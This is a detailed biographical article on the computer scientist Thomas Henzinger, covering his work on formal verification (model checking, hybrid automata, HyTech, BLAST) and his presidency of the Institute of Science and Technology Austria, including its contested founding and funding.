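# Thomas A. Henzinger: computer scientist and founding president of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria

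## Henzinger's career and the field he works in

Thomas A. Henzinger, born in Linz in 1962, is an Austrian computer scientist. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. In the 1990s he helped found the branch of the field that deals with machines in which software controls something physical, such as a heater. From September 2009 to the end of 2022 he was the first president of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, or "IST Austria" until 2022), a centre for basic research and graduate education in Klosterneuburg, near Vienna. As president he dealt with hiring, budgets and politics while continuing to run a research group. He is still a professor at ISTA, and since 2023 he has chaired FORWIT, the council that advises the Austrian government on research, science and innovation.

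### Posts and degrees

Henzinger earned a diploma in computer science, with distinction, at Johannes Kepler University in Linz and then a master's degree in computer and information sciences at the University of Delaware, according to IST Austria's *Professor Thomas A. Henzinger Appointed First President of I.S.T. Austria* (2008). He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1991. The dates below are from the career list in ISTA's *Henzinger_Thomas Group*.

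| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Postdoctoral researcher | Université Joseph Fourier, Grenoble |
| 1992–95 | Assistant professor | Cornell University |
| 1996–97 | Assistant professor | University of California, Berkeley |
| 1997–98 | Associate professor | University of California, Berkeley |
| 1998–2004 | Professor | University of California, Berkeley |
| 1999–2000 | Director | Max Planck Institute for Computer Science, Saarbrücken |
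| 2004–09 | Professor | EPFL, Lausanne |
| since 2009 | Professor (president until 2022) | ISTA, Klosterneuburg |

Henzinger held the Saarbrücken directorship while he was a professor at Berkeley. Sources differ slightly on its dates, and Academia Europaea's *Thomas Henzinger* lists only 1999. He moved to Lausanne in April 2004 but stayed on at Berkeley as an adjunct professor.

Henzinger's stay in Grenoble was short but important. Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of automatic verification, worked there, and in 1992 the two men and two of Sifakis's Grenoble colleagues published a paper on checking real-time systems. Henzinger and his student Pei-Hsin Ho then built a program called HyTech. The references in Henzinger's memoir of the period, *Reminiscences of a Real-Time Researcher* (2025), include the 1992 paper and the program's full name, the Cornell HYbrid TECHnology tool.

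### The presidency: 2009 to 2022

The search committee for ISTA's first president began work in June 2007 and had about 100 names by spring 2008. It narrowed these to fewer than ten and in June settled on a leading candidate, who showed great interest but then declined. The committee then looked for new candidates instead of returning to those it had passed over. Haim Harari, the former president of Israel's Weizmann Institute who led the search, recalls in ISTA's *From the Ground Up* (2022) that someone recommended Henzinger in an unexpected email. The board of trustees appointed him on 4 December 2008.

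Henzinger took office as president on 1 September 2009. Until then, an executive committee under Harari had carried out the president's functions (IST Austria, 2009). Henzinger continued his research as president. In *An Interview with Thomas Henzinger* (2017), he told the computer scientist Luca Aceto that switching between administrative and scientific problems was difficult, but that talking to his students and postdocs almost daily kept him sane. He said that staying involved in research also let him see the administration from the other side and gave him more credibility with the scientists he was trying to recruit.

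The board reappointed him for further four-year terms in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The last term began on 1 September 2021 and would have run to the end of August 2025. Before accepting it, he told the board that he did not plan to serve it in full and wished to return to full-time science (IST Austria, 2020). His departure sixteen months into the term therefore did not surprise the trustees. In February 2022, ISTA named Martin Hetzer as his successor and gave the date of the handover (*Martin Hetzer Appointed New President*, 2022).

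Published accounts differ on whether the presidency ended in 2022 or 2023. Henzinger's term ended on 31 December 2022, and Martin Hetzer, a molecular biologist from the Salk Institute in California, took office the next day. The 2023 date comes from a ceremony on 27 April of that year, at which Hetzer received a new chain of office and Henzinger handed over the presidency in what ISTA's *Inauguration of Martin Hetzer* (2023) described as a symbolic act. Henzinger therefore served from September 2009 to December 2022, a term of thirteen years and four months that ISTA rounds sometimes to thirteen years and sometimes to fourteen.

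### Checking every behaviour: two traffic lights

The best-known technique in Henzinger's field is model checking, an automatic form of formal verification in which a program explores every behaviour of a mathematical model of a system. According to Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking*, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed it in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Sifakis arrived at it independently. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for this and related work.

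A crossing with two traffic lights is enough to show the method. One light faces north–south traffic and the other east–west, and each is either red or green. Both start red. The lights change one at a time. A red light may turn green only while the other is red, and a green light may turn red at any moment. The requirement is that the two must never both be green. There are four combined states:

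| State | North–south | East–west | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | red | red | B or C |
| B | green | red | A |
| C | red | green | A |
| D (bad) | green | green | B or C |

The checker starts at A and marks B and C as reachable. From B and C the rules lead only back to A, so there are no new states to find and the search is complete. It has not reached D, because the rules lead out of D but not into it. This proves that under these rules the lights will never both be green, however long the crossing runs.

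If an engineer drops the rule that the lights change one at a time, both red lights in state A may turn green at the same instant, so D is one step from the start. The checker reports that step as a counterexample, and the engineer can replay it and repair the rules. Such mistakes are common in concurrent software, in which several processes run in parallel and interact. Each process looks correct alone, and the fault lies in an unlucky coincidence between them, so the bug can surface after years without a failure.

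Testing would be a poor way to look for that coincidence, because a test follows one run of the system for a while and stops. Under the original rules, each change from A can go to either of two lights, and the next change returns to A. The crossing therefore has 2ⁿ different runs of 2n changes, which means 1,024 runs of twenty changes and more than a billion of sixty. Testers can only sample these runs, but the model checker covers all of them, including the endless ones, by visiting three states, because it tracks states rather than the histories that led to them. Dershowitz and Waldinger (2019) likewise write in *Zohar Manna (1939–2018)* that the need for formal proof is growing because programs and hardware now interact in too many ways to test adequately.

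The method has two limits. The proof covers only the model, so a short circuit can still turn both real lamps green if nobody included short circuits in the model. The number of states also doubles with each additional light, so ten lights have 1,024 combined states and seventy have more than 10²¹. Much of the research in the field has gone into ways of covering that many states without listing them one by one.

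The requirement itself also has to be precise, and this is the job of temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. Amir Pnueli, an Israeli computer scientist, is particularly noted at NYU, where he later taught, for bringing it into computer science. Its basic vocabulary includes "always" and "eventually". The requirement for the crossing becomes:

*always: not (north–south green and east–west green)*

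This is a safety property: something bad never happens. A crossing whose lights stay red for ever satisfies it perfectly, so a second requirement is necessary:

*always: if north–south is red, then eventually north–south is green*

This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The rules given above don't guarantee it, because the sequence A, C can repeat forever without breaking any of them, leaving north–south traffic waiting. A model checker finds this loop at once. No finite test could establish the violation, because the light might still turn green after the tester stops watching. Hardware manufacturers now commonly use tools based on temporal logic, according to Academia Europaea's *Obituary* of Pnueli.

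### The Stanford thesis and Manna's school

A requirement that something "eventually" happen sets no deadline, though, so a light that turns green after a hundred years still meets it. In his 295-page doctoral thesis, *The temporal specification and verification of real-time systems*, Henzinger (1991) added numerical time limits to such requirements in the model, the language and the methods of proof.

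The older models ruled out endless waiting through fairness assumptions, which mean roughly that a step that remains possible will eventually be taken. Henzinger replaced these with time limits on the steps and called the resulting models timed transition systems. At the crossing, a limit might be that the waiting light turns green within 90 seconds of turning red.

He presented two extended logics for the requirements. Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans had described in a 1990 article, attaches a time bound to the operator, so that "eventually" becomes "within 90 seconds". Timed temporal logic has a new kind of quantifier, which names the time of an event so that a later part of the formula can refer to it. For example, a formula can state that if the light turns red at time *x*, then it turns green at some later time *y*, and *y* ≤ *x* + 90. Henzinger also built a framework for classifying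 real-time logics by what they can express and how much computation they require. More expressive logics tend to require more computation, and no algorithm may be able to check a logic that can express everything an engineer wants.

The thesis then gave two methods of proof. Model-checking algorithms handle systems with finitely many states. Other systems need deductive methods, in which a person finds a statement that holds at the start and that no step can make false. For the original crossing, that statement can be "at least one light is red." It is true in state A. A light may turn green only while the other is red, so one stays red, and a light turning red cannot make the statement false. This proof does not require listing the states, and a version of it works for any number of lights.

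Much of this framework came from his supervisor, Zohar Manna (1939–2018), and from Pnueli. In the late 1970s the two began applying temporal logic to concurrent programs, in a collaboration that produced about 45 joint works, and they later extended this approach with their students to timed systems. Their existing logic, model and style of proof could handle the order of events but not the amount of time between them. In *Temporal proof methodologies for real-time systems* (1991), Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli added a clock to the model and extended the logic and proof framework to match.

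Manna seems to have seen the gap himself. Rajeev Alur, another of his students who finished in 1991, thanks him in *Techniques for Automatic Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991) for an introduction to temporal logics and for directing him to the "relatively unexplored area of real-time logics". The two students treated time differently. Henzinger used digital clocks, which tick in whole units and so cannot separate an event at 3.2 seconds from one at 3.7, and argued that a wide variety of real systems fit his abstractions. Alur modelled time by the real numbers, so that there is always another instant between any two, and argued that this density is crucial for systems that respond to events without a common clock. The choice affects automation because whole ticks are easier to count, while dense time gives even a simple system infinitely many states. Henzinger and Alur had been publishing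 together on real-time logics since 1989 and continued to do so for years despite this difference.

Henzinger made his name with his work on hybrid automata, which are models that combine discrete modes with continuous change. They extend models that use clocks, the simplest example of a quantity that changes continuously. A hybrid automaton can, for example, describe how a temperature changes as a heater switches on and off.

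Over his career, Henzinger has defended three positions that have all met with doubt. He holds that mathematical proof can be used to check complex systems, including those with physical parts and a very large number of states. As president of ISTA, he maintained that Austria could build a world-class basic-research institute from scratch. In his later research and his advice to government, he argues that AI systems need technical checks and a workable legal framework.

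## Checking software and machines by proof: his main results and honours

In its strongest form, Henzinger's position on proof is that a model of a machine that reacts to the physical world can be exact enough for a computer to check everything the machine might do. This was far from obvious in the early 1990s, because model checking works by visiting states, and even the temperature of one room can take infinitely many values. Henzinger (1996) stated the aim more cautiously in *The theory of hybrid automata*, writing that methods for finite-state systems can also analyse "certain systems" with infinitely many states. It turned out to be hard to determine which systems those are.

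### A thermostat that reacts late

He used the hybrid automaton, a model he introduced with Alur, Courcoubetis and Ho in *Hybrid Automata* (1993). It has a finite number of modes and a finite number of continuous variables. In each mode, a flow condition limits the rates at which the variables may change, and an invariant limits how long the system may stay. A jump condition states when the system may switch to another mode and what the switch does to the variables. The system may stay in a mode after a jump becomes possible, but it must leave before the invariant becomes false.

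Suppose a thermostat should turn a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, but may react up to half a minute late. The room cools by 1 to 2 degrees a minute when the heater is off, depending on the weather, and warms by 2 to 4 when it is on. The model needs two variables, the temperature *x* and a clock *t*. The clock counts the minutes since the thermostat should have switched the heater on or off, and stays at zero when no switch is due.

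| Mode | Change in *x* per minute | Invariant | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −2 to −1 | *x* ≥ 19 | at *x* = 19, to "Off, overdue" |
| Off, overdue | −2 to −1 | *t* ≤ 0.5 | at any moment, to "On" |
| On | 2 to 4 | *x* ≤ 21 | at *x* = 21, to "On, overdue" |
| On, overdue | 2 to 4 | *t* ≤ 0.5 | at any moment, to "Off" |

The room starts at 21 degrees with the heater off. A checker can't try every temperature, so it computes with ranges. The temperature first falls to 19, so everything from 19 to 21 is reachable. The heater is now due to switch on, but this can take up to 0.5 minutes. After a delay of *t* minutes the temperature is between 19 − 2*t* and 19 − *t*, so the heater comes on somewhere between 18 and 19 degrees. The room then warms to 21, where the heater is due to switch off. Another delay of up to 0.5 minutes takes the temperature to between 21 + 2*t* and 21 + 4*t*, so the heater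 goes off somewhere between 21 and 23. The temperature falls to 19 again, and from there the automaton can only repeat what the checker has already covered. The reachable range is therefore 18 to 23 degrees.

This proves that the room never falls below 18 degrees, for every combination of weather and delay and for any length of time. The stricter requirement "never below 18.5" fails, and the checker can produce a run that breaks it. In that run, the room cools at 2 degrees a minute, reaches 19 after one minute, and is at 18 when the controller reacts half a minute later. The stricter requirement holds if the controller is never more than a quarter of a minute late.

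### HyTech

HyTech carried out such computations automatically. It was the first model checker for systems that mix discrete and continuous change, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Thomas Henzinger ForMemRS*. *HyTech* (1997), by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, describes how it worked. For each mode, the program stores the states found so far as a set of linear inequalities, which define a collection of polyhedra. In each round it adds every state the system can reach by one more jump or one more stretch of continuous change. When a round adds nothing, the program stops and checks whether any stored state is unsafe.

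The continuous step is exact only for linear hybrid automata, in which the permitted rates of change depend on the mode and not on the current values of the variables. A straight line can then replace any curve between the same two points, and the reachable set has flat sides. Real rooms don't fit this model because they cool more slowly as they approach the outside temperature.

Henzinger responded by relaxing the model. In the paper's thermostat example, the temperature *x* changes at a rate of 5 − *x* degrees a minute with the heater on and −*x* with it off, and the heater turns on at 1 degree and off at 3. Between those limits the heating rate stays between 2 and 4 and the cooling rate between 1 and 3, so fixed ranges can replace the equations. The relaxed model allows everything the original does and more, so if it is safe, the original is too. If it fails, the failure may be one the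 original could never produce, in which case the engineer has to tighten the model and try again.

The same example shows how much the slack can affect a result. Henzinger and colleagues asked whether the heater could run for 40 minutes or more of the first hour, and HyTech ruled this out after 73 rounds. The tightest bound it could prove was 36 minutes. When they split the heating mode in two at 2 degrees, so that each half had a narrower range of rates, the bound fell to 33⅓ minutes. A different translation, which replaces the temperature with the time since the last switch, lowered it to 23.51 minutes. Solving the equations by hand gives about 23.3 minutes. The first bound was therefore correct but more than 50% above the true figure, and the tighter bounds took extra modelling work.

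HyTech could also calculate design values. In one example, a train approaches a level crossing at up to 50 metres per unit of time, and the gate closes five units after a sensor detects the train, measured on a clock that may run 10% fast or slow. The gate must be closed whenever the train is within 10 metres of the crossing. HyTech calculated that this holds if and only if the sensor is more than 287 7⁄9 metres from the crossing. A hand calculation gives the same result, since a slow clock takes up to 5 ÷ 0.9 units to count to five, in which time the train travels up to 277 7⁄9 metres, and the 10 metres are then added. The tool's case studies include systems that are much harder to work out by hand, such as an aircraft landing gear, a steam boiler and an audio protocol from Philips.

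Its developers recommended faster, specialised tools instead for systems whose only continuous variables are clocks. They also recommended numerical methods for systems that are complicated mainly in their continuous part, because the linear approximation would be too crude.

### Searches that never end

The thermostat search ended after a few rounds, but the method does not guarantee that every search will end. Whether a given hybrid automaton can ever reach a given state is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Alur, Henzinger and their co-authors acknowledged this in the 1993 paper that introduced the model.

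Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, located a boundary between hybrid automata for which reachability is decidable and those for which it is not. Alur and David Dill had already shown that it is decidable for timed automata, in which every continuous variable is a clock. The 1998 paper showed that it remains decidable for a wider class, the initialized rectangular automata. In these, each variable has its own fixed range of rates in each mode, the automaton never compares variables with different ranges, and a variable gets a new value whenever its range changes. The proof translates such an automaton with *n* variables into a timed automaton with 2*n* + 1 clocks.

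Adding even one stopwatch (a clock that can pause and then continue from the same value) to a timed automaton takes it outside this class and makes reachability undecidable. Earlier work had needed three stopwatches to show this. The proof uses the automaton to imitate a machine with two counters, which can carry out any computation, so a method for deciding reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts.

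The thermostat with late switches lies outside the decidable class because the temperature keeps its value when the heater switches and the rate changes. Its search still ended, and Henzinger and colleagues relied mainly on this point in their reply in the HyTech paper. They observed that many searches end naturally and that an engineer can force others to end by limiting the time span. They added that a guarantee of termination is of little value if the computer runs out of memory first. That is a fair answer for someone who wants results, but the user of a slow search cannot tell whether it is about to finish or will run for ever.

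The limit also remains when the model is made less exact. A hybrid automaton can react at one exact instant, which no physical device can do. In the full version of his 1996 paper, Henzinger considered whether this idealisation causes the limit, and reported that a "fuzzy" theory, which works with bundles of almost identical runs, gives much the same results.

### BLAST and the number of states

In software the main difficulty is again the number of states. Twenty 32-bit variables have 2⁶⁴⁰ possible combinations of values, so a checker has to ignore most of what a program does. The usual approach in 2002 was to pick a few yes-or-no facts about the program, such as "the lock is held", and check a simplified program that tracked only these. If the check found an error that could not occur in the real program, the tool added facts, rebuilt the whole simplified program and started again. In *Lazy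 Abstraction*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) showed how to avoid restarting. Their tool BLAST, written at Berkeley for C programs, continues the same search and adds facts only in the parts of the program that need them.

Their example is a loop that takes a lock and copies the variable `new` into `old`. It then either releases the lock and adds one to `new`, or does neither. The loop repeats until the two variables are equal, after which the program releases the lock. The program must never release a lock it does not hold. At first BLAST tracks only the lock. It finds an apparent error, in which the program releases the lock inside the loop, leaves the loop and releases the lock again. BLAST then follows this path backwards and works out what would have to be true at each point for the error to happen. Just before the program takes the lock, `new` + 1 would have to equal `new`,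 which is impossible. A theorem prover confirms this, and its proof shows that BLAST also needs to track whether `new` equals `old`. BLAST resumes from that point with the extra fact and finds no error. Another branch of the program requires a different fact, which BLAST tracks only there.

On an 800 MHz computer, BLAST needed 2.05 seconds and five facts to prove that a 6,473-line Windows floppy-disk driver used its locks correctly. A simplified 370-line serial driver needed 28 facts, but never more than 18 at any one point. By the time Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues published *Software Verification with Blast*, the tool had handled drivers with tens of thousands of lines.

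This weakens the objection about the number of states where a requirement depends on few facts, but does not refute it. The 2002 paper also proves that no algorithm can decide whether a finite set of facts will suffice. *Static Verification “Under The Hood”*, a paper by later developers of BLAST, reports that the tool may stop with an error or loop for ever.

In one early test, BLAST wrongly reported that a Linux driver could release a lock twice after an internal system error. The system crashes at that point, so the second release never happens, but the researchers had not included the crash in their model. They changed the requirement to exclude such cases, and BLAST proved that the driver met it. Gaps in the model could also hide real faults, since Henzinger and colleagues assumed that library functions unknown to the tool leave the tracked facts unchanged, and they simplified how C programs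 calculate memory addresses.

### Strategies and interfaces

A driver depends on the rest of the operating system, and a thermostat depends on the weather. In such cases it is natural to ask what a component can achieve whatever its surroundings do. Temporal logic in its older forms could express that something happens on every run of a system, or on at least one. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), added requirements about what a group of components can enforce. The formula

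*⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually p*

means that the members of group *A* have a strategy that makes *p* true sooner or later, whatever everyone else does. Take two processes, *a* and *b*. Process *a* can set a variable *x* to true, and *b* can do the same with *y*. Both start false, and once true they stay true. Then *a* alone can enforce *x*. It cannot enforce "*x* and *y*", because *b* may leave *y* false for ever, but *a* and *b* together can.

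The difference mattered in practice when a multiprocessor design called Gigamax was verified. The verifiers had stated that each processor must always be able to reach a memory cell eventually, but their formula meant only that it could do so if all the processors cooperated. The alternating-time version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

To check such a formula, the algorithm works backwards from the goal. It finds the states from which the group can force the next state to be a goal state, adds them to the goal states, and repeats until it finds no new ones. The time grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves and the length of the formula. But, as Alur and colleagues point out, the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. If the components can see only part of the overall state, the problem is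 in general undecidable. The paper by Alur and colleagues has 1,342 citations in the Scopus database.

Interface automata, which Henzinger developed with Luca de Alfaro, apply the same game idea to joining components. An ordinary interface lists the operations a component offers and the types of data they accept. An interface automaton also describes the order in which the operations can be called. Henzinger's lecture slides *Interface-based Design 3* give the example of a file server whose clients must open a file, read it and then close it. A client that opens the file twice in a row is incompatible with the server, even though each call is valid on its own.

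Compatibility is less clear when two components also depend on a third party. In an example from *Interface-based Design 4*, a component tries to send a message, tries once more if the channel refuses it, and reports failure after a second refusal. Its client cannot receive a failure report. De Alfaro and Henzinger nevertheless count the two as compatible, because a channel that never refuses twice prevents the failure report. The checker combines the two automata and removes the error states, along with every state from which the components could reach an error by their own steps. If the starting state remains, some environment can make the pair work. The remaining automaton is the interface of the combined component, and it now includes the requirement that the channel never refuse twice.

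This partly answers the objection that a proof covers only the model, because the assumptions are written down and a program can compare them with what the neighbouring component does. But at the edge of the system there is always something that nobody designed. If someone opens a window and the room with the thermostat cools by 3 degrees a minute, a half-minute delay lets it fall to 17.5 degrees. Only measurement can establish that the room never cools by more than 2 degrees a minute.

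### Prizes, grants and academies

Several of Henzinger's papers have won awards for their lasting influence. In 2011 he and de Alfaro received the ACM SIGSOFT Impact Paper Award for interface automata. The Logic in Computer Science conference gave its Test-of-Time Award in 2012 to the 1992 paper on real-time systems by Henzinger and Sifakis's group, and in 2020 to a paper by de Alfaro and Henzinger on games in which the players move simultaneously. In 2014 a paper that improved how BLAST extracts new facts from proofs won the award for the most influential paper of the 2004 POPL conference on programming languages. ISTA also lists a Test-of-Time Award from Embedded Systems Week in 2020.

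Henzinger received two larger prizes for his research as a whole. In 2012 the Austrian Science Fund gave him the Wittgenstein Award, Austria's highest scientific distinction. In 2015 he received the Royal Society's Milner Award for advances in the verification and synthesis of "reactive, real-time, and hybrid computer systems", which covers both his doctoral work and hybrid automata. The 2027 Milner Award goes to Monika Henzinger, another ISTA professor, as News.at reported in August 2026. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science gave him its annual award in 2019.

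Henzinger has received two ERC Advanced Grants. The first, from 2010, supported work on quantitative models, which measure how well a system behaves, whereas a classical model checker gives only a yes-or-no result. The second, VAMOS, is for runtime monitoring.

Henzinger joined the German academy Leopoldina in 2005, Academia Europaea in 2006 and the Austrian Academy of Sciences in 2011. The US National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2020, and the Royal Society in 2024.

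ISTA lists Henzinger as a Fellow of the Royal Society, while Academia Europaea's *Thomas A. Henzinger* has "Foreign Member". The Society elected him as a Foreign Member, and its page gives him the letters ForMemRS. Under the statutes of the Royal Society (2025), this is the route for scientists who are neither citizens nor long-term residents of a Commonwealth country or Ireland. The statutes also allow anyone elected by any route to be called a "Fellow of the Royal Society", so ISTA's wording is also acceptable. The Royal Society (2026) now uses it too, putting the letters FRS after the name of Peter Zoller, a physicist in Innsbruck, in its list of new Fellows for that year.

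## Building a research institute from nothing: the presidency of 2009 to 2022

Henzinger's second position, that Austria could build a world-class basic-research institute from scratch, was in dispute years before he became involved. The idea came from the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who in 2004 brought together twelve scientists from around the world to discuss it. In *Professor im Wunderland*, Haim Harari told Nowak and Thonke that this meeting produced a one-page plan that the group called the Ten Commandments. Harari's model was the Weizmann Institute, where scientists pursue their own questions and neither government nor business directs them. The Niederösterreichische Landeskorrespondenz, the press service of Lower Austria, quoted him as wanting independent researchers "without directives".

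Many people applauded the aim, but the label "elite university" annoyed even people who shared that aim. Bruno Buchberger, a professor in Linz, had once planned a very similar graduate school. Buchberger (2005), in *Oberösterreichs großes Potenzial an Elite-Forschung und –Lehre*, objected that nobody can claim to be an elite before creating one, or claim the title for themselves alone. Harari also thought an institute should prove itself before calling itself elite.

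### The quarrel over Gugging

Trouble began with the choice of site. Vienna, Lower Austria, Upper Austria and Styria all applied, and in February 2006 the federal government chose a former psychiatric hospital in Maria Gugging, a part of Klosterneuburg. The federal court of audit, the Rechnungshof (2008), later reconstructed the decision. A team of five set out to score the sites on three criteria: general profile, scientific surroundings and the property itself. During the scoring it added a fourth, the province's funding offer. The team's chairman and a consultant then lowered the maximum points for the first three criteria and changed their weights. The Vienna site, St. Marx, had led on all three before these changes. Afterwards it led only on scientific surroundings, while Gugging led on general profile and funding. The team then ranked the sites by their placings on each criterion instead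 of their total points, which put Gugging first.

The auditors found no good reason for the changes. The ministry replied that it understood the criticism, but that Lower Austria's commitment and its offer, 40 million euros higher than Vienna's, had been decisive. One member of the team withdrew his agreement three days after the vote because he thought the money could not make up for the site's low scores on science and property. The chairman soon came to agree with him.

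Times Higher Education's *Anger grows in clash over elite university site* (2006) reported the reactions. Zeilinger left the project with two colleagues and called the choice a "rash decision that favours a sub-optimal solution". The molecular biologist Renée Schroeder did not believe any top scientist would come to such a place. Peter Mayerhofer, an economist, argued that much research grows out of informal contacts, which would be hard to build so far from Vienna's universities. Thirty-nine Austrian scientists working abroad asked the minister, Elisabeth Gehrer, to reconsider without regard to party politics. Her conservative party governed Lower Austria, while the Social Democrats governed Vienna. The opposition's science spokesman pointed out that Nazi doctors had killed about 600 patients at the hospital. The students' union called the whole project "a waste of money".

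Gehrer replied that the campus was ready for immediate use and hoped to have students there by October 2006. According to the Niederösterreichische Landeskorrespondenz, she also claimed the support of all Austria's scientific institutions, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the resignations. The campus did not open until June 2009.

Harari had already agreed to help, on condition that independent experts from abroad took charge. He, Olaf Kübler of ETH Zurich and Hubert Markl of the Max Planck Society wrote the plan for the institute in June 2006. Its main rule was that the institute should hire the best available scientists, let them determine the research fields, and enter only fields in which it could lead the world. Harari said the institute would be a failure if it did not have 500 people by 2017.

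The sceptics' strongest argument was about funding. The first 15a agreement, between the federal government and Lower Austria, provided 225 million euros for ten years of operation, but the study behind the plan had put the cost at 360.85 million. The Rechnungshof found a gap of 135.85 million, which the institute had to fill with research grants and other outside money. Because the federal government would match this money euro for euro up to 95 million, raising about 68 million would have been enough, but at the time of the audit in spring 2007 the institute had not yet hired any scientists who could apply for it.

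Germany had considered starting an elite graduate school of its own but chose instead to give more money to promising existing universities, according to *Austrian Institute of Science and Technology Looks to be on the Starting* (2007). The article describes an Italian institute founded in 2003 as struggling. Christoph Kratky, the head of the Austrian Science Fund, thought the institute at Gugging could manage without close neighbours only if it grew large enough to sustain itself.

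### The president's own measure

The auditors considered the choice of president and scientists by far the most important condition for success, but the search for a president stalled when the first candidate withdrew. At Henzinger's interview, the board asked him how it should judge him at the end of his tenure. As Kübler recalls in ISTA's retrospective, he said he would be satisfied if he consistently found and appointed outstanding scientists. This standard is demanding but difficult to check, because the institute itself decides who is outstanding when it hires them.

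Austria-Forum's *Institute of Science and Technology* quotes Henzinger as saying he was "humbly trying to implement the blueprint" of Harari, Kübler and Markl. The credit for the institute's principles therefore belongs mainly to them, and Henzinger's contribution lies in how he applied them.

Recruitment took much of Henzinger's time. According to Georg Schneider, the managing director, he asked experts for their opinions on each professorial candidate and questioned every detail of the application. Claus Raidl, the steel executive who had brought in Harari and later chaired the board, praised his ability to judge work in fields far from his own. Both men were speaking at his farewell, where praise was to be expected. The jobs were also attractive because new professors ran their own groups from the start and there were only two ranks, assistant professor and professor.

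Henzinger was also the first dean of the graduate school. The whole institute shares this one school, and students work in three research groups during their first year before joining one. A student who arrives to study biology can therefore move into computer science, and the computer scientists attracted some students this way. By the end of 2022, more than 150 students had earned doctorates.

Under its founding law, the institute was to do basic research but also consider commercial uses. At Henzinger's urging, ISTA set up a technology transfer office, and he created the post of vice president to oversee it. By the time he left, there were five spin-off companies by the office's count. In 2022 the institute received two large donations, 25 million euros from the estate of the entrepreneur Magdalena Walz and 5 million from the energy company Verbund. The donations paid for its first two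 named professorships, but their total equals only about five weeks of the public funding that ISTA can receive from 2027.

The institute's future therefore depended on the 15a agreement. The original ran to 2016. A renewal in 2012 extended the funding to 2026 and allowed for up to 90 groups, and a second, in September 2021, covers 2027 to 2036 and up to 150 groups. Schneider recalls Henzinger "ferociously" defending his plans before the science minister. Henzinger could also cite a panel led by the biologist David Baltimore, which had praised the institute in 2011 and recommended longer funding commitments.

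### Growth and cost

The institute grew much faster than its founders had planned. The 2019 figures below come from *Errichtung des zweiten Verwaltungsgebäudes für das Institute of Science and Technology* (2021), a report by the province's auditors, the Landesrechnungshof Niederösterreich. The other figures come from ISTA.

| Year | Research groups | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | 37 |
| 2019 | 53 | 777 |
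| 2022 | 75 | over 1,000 |
| 2026 | over 90 | over 1,300 |
| 2036 (planned) | 150 | over 2,000 |

The original plan was for up to 30 groups after about ten years. In 2022, ISTA had 75 professors under contract and 68 groups on campus. Of the 75 professors, 58 had received an ERC grant, although ISTA does not state how many won it before they arrived.

The cost also grew. Lower Austria's governor, Erwin Pröll, had expected an investment of 1.2 billion euros over 20 years, according to the Niederösterreichische Landeskorrespondenz. For 2007 to 2026, the federal government eventually promised 1.278 billion euros and the province up to 479.5 million, for a total of up to about 1.76 billion. But this money was to fund 90 research groups instead of 30.

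The agreement for 2027 to 2036 provides up to 3.3 billion euros, or 330 million a year. ISTA will reach 150 groups only at the end of the period. If it grows steadily from 90, it will average 120 groups and receive at most 2.75 million euros per group per year. With 150 groups, the maximum would be 2.2 million. These figures include buildings, administration and the graduate school, but not research grants from elsewhere.

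The full amount is not guaranteed, because a third of the federal share of 2.46 billion depends on how much outside money ISTA raises. Without that third, the total public contribution would be about 2.46 billion, or 1.6 million per group per year at full size. The 2006 agreement provided about 1.5 million per planned group per year, including the land, at the prices of the time. The institute has become much larger, but it is unclear whether the cost per group has risen after inflation.

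### What outsiders found

The law requires an evaluation every four years. In 2011 there was little research to judge, so Baltimore's panel looked mainly at the institute's structures and first appointments. The first substantial evaluation of the science came in 2015. ISTA's board commissioned it and the board's chairman appointed the reviewers, which is not ideal. But the six reviewers included three Nobel laureates and a Turing Award winner, who had little reason to flatter a young Austrian institute.

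In *2015 Evaluation of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria*, Kornberg, Ball and colleagues (2016) were impressed by the institute's research grants. Half of the 40 professors had won ERC grants. Their success rate of 44% was the highest of any large institution in Europe, ahead of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They had won about 15% of all ERC grants awarded to research groups in Austria, although the institute had received less than 1% of federal research money since its founding.

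Comparing the 1% with the 15% is not quite fair, because federal research money also pays for work that ERC grants are not meant for, such as applied research. ISTA also chose its fields and people for the kind of research the ERC funds, whereas a university has to cover and teach many subjects. These differences probably do not explain all of such a large gap, but the gap does not show that ISTA is fifteen times as efficient.

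The panel was less enthusiastic about the institute's standing. Harari had told its members that the institute aimed to be among the world's top ten research centres, alongside Weizmann and Rockefeller University. They found the professors strong, but wrote that "few rank in the highest level of international distinction", partly because many were young. They considered recruiting established stars the biggest challenge. By Henzinger's own measure, he had succeeded by 2015 in finding promising scientists, but not yet many leading ones.

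The panel was also troubled by the lack of chemistry. The biologists' hiring priorities put strengthening existing fields first and adding new ones, such as genomics and molecular biology, last, and the panel wanted the new fields first. ISTA acted on at least the first concern, opening a chemistry building in 2021. A third panel, under the physicist Serge Haroche, concluded in 2019 that the institute's first ten years had met the goals set by its funders.

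Most of the early predictions about the site did not come true. All but one of the 40 professors had come from institutions abroad, and Kornberg and colleagues described two of the mathematicians, László Erdős and Robert Seiringer, as world-class, which answers Schroeder. Mayerhofer's point about informal contacts is harder to settle. More than 80% of the institute's papers had co-authors from elsewhere, but that figure does not show how many of them worked in Vienna. The panel had the impression that relations with other Austrian institutions were good, but had gathered no details. Lower Austria spent almost 2.3 million euros between 2011 and 2019 on a direct bus to Vienna. The site also had plenty of room to build, which mattered more as the plans grew. Zeilinger himself later joined the executive committee of the institute's board.

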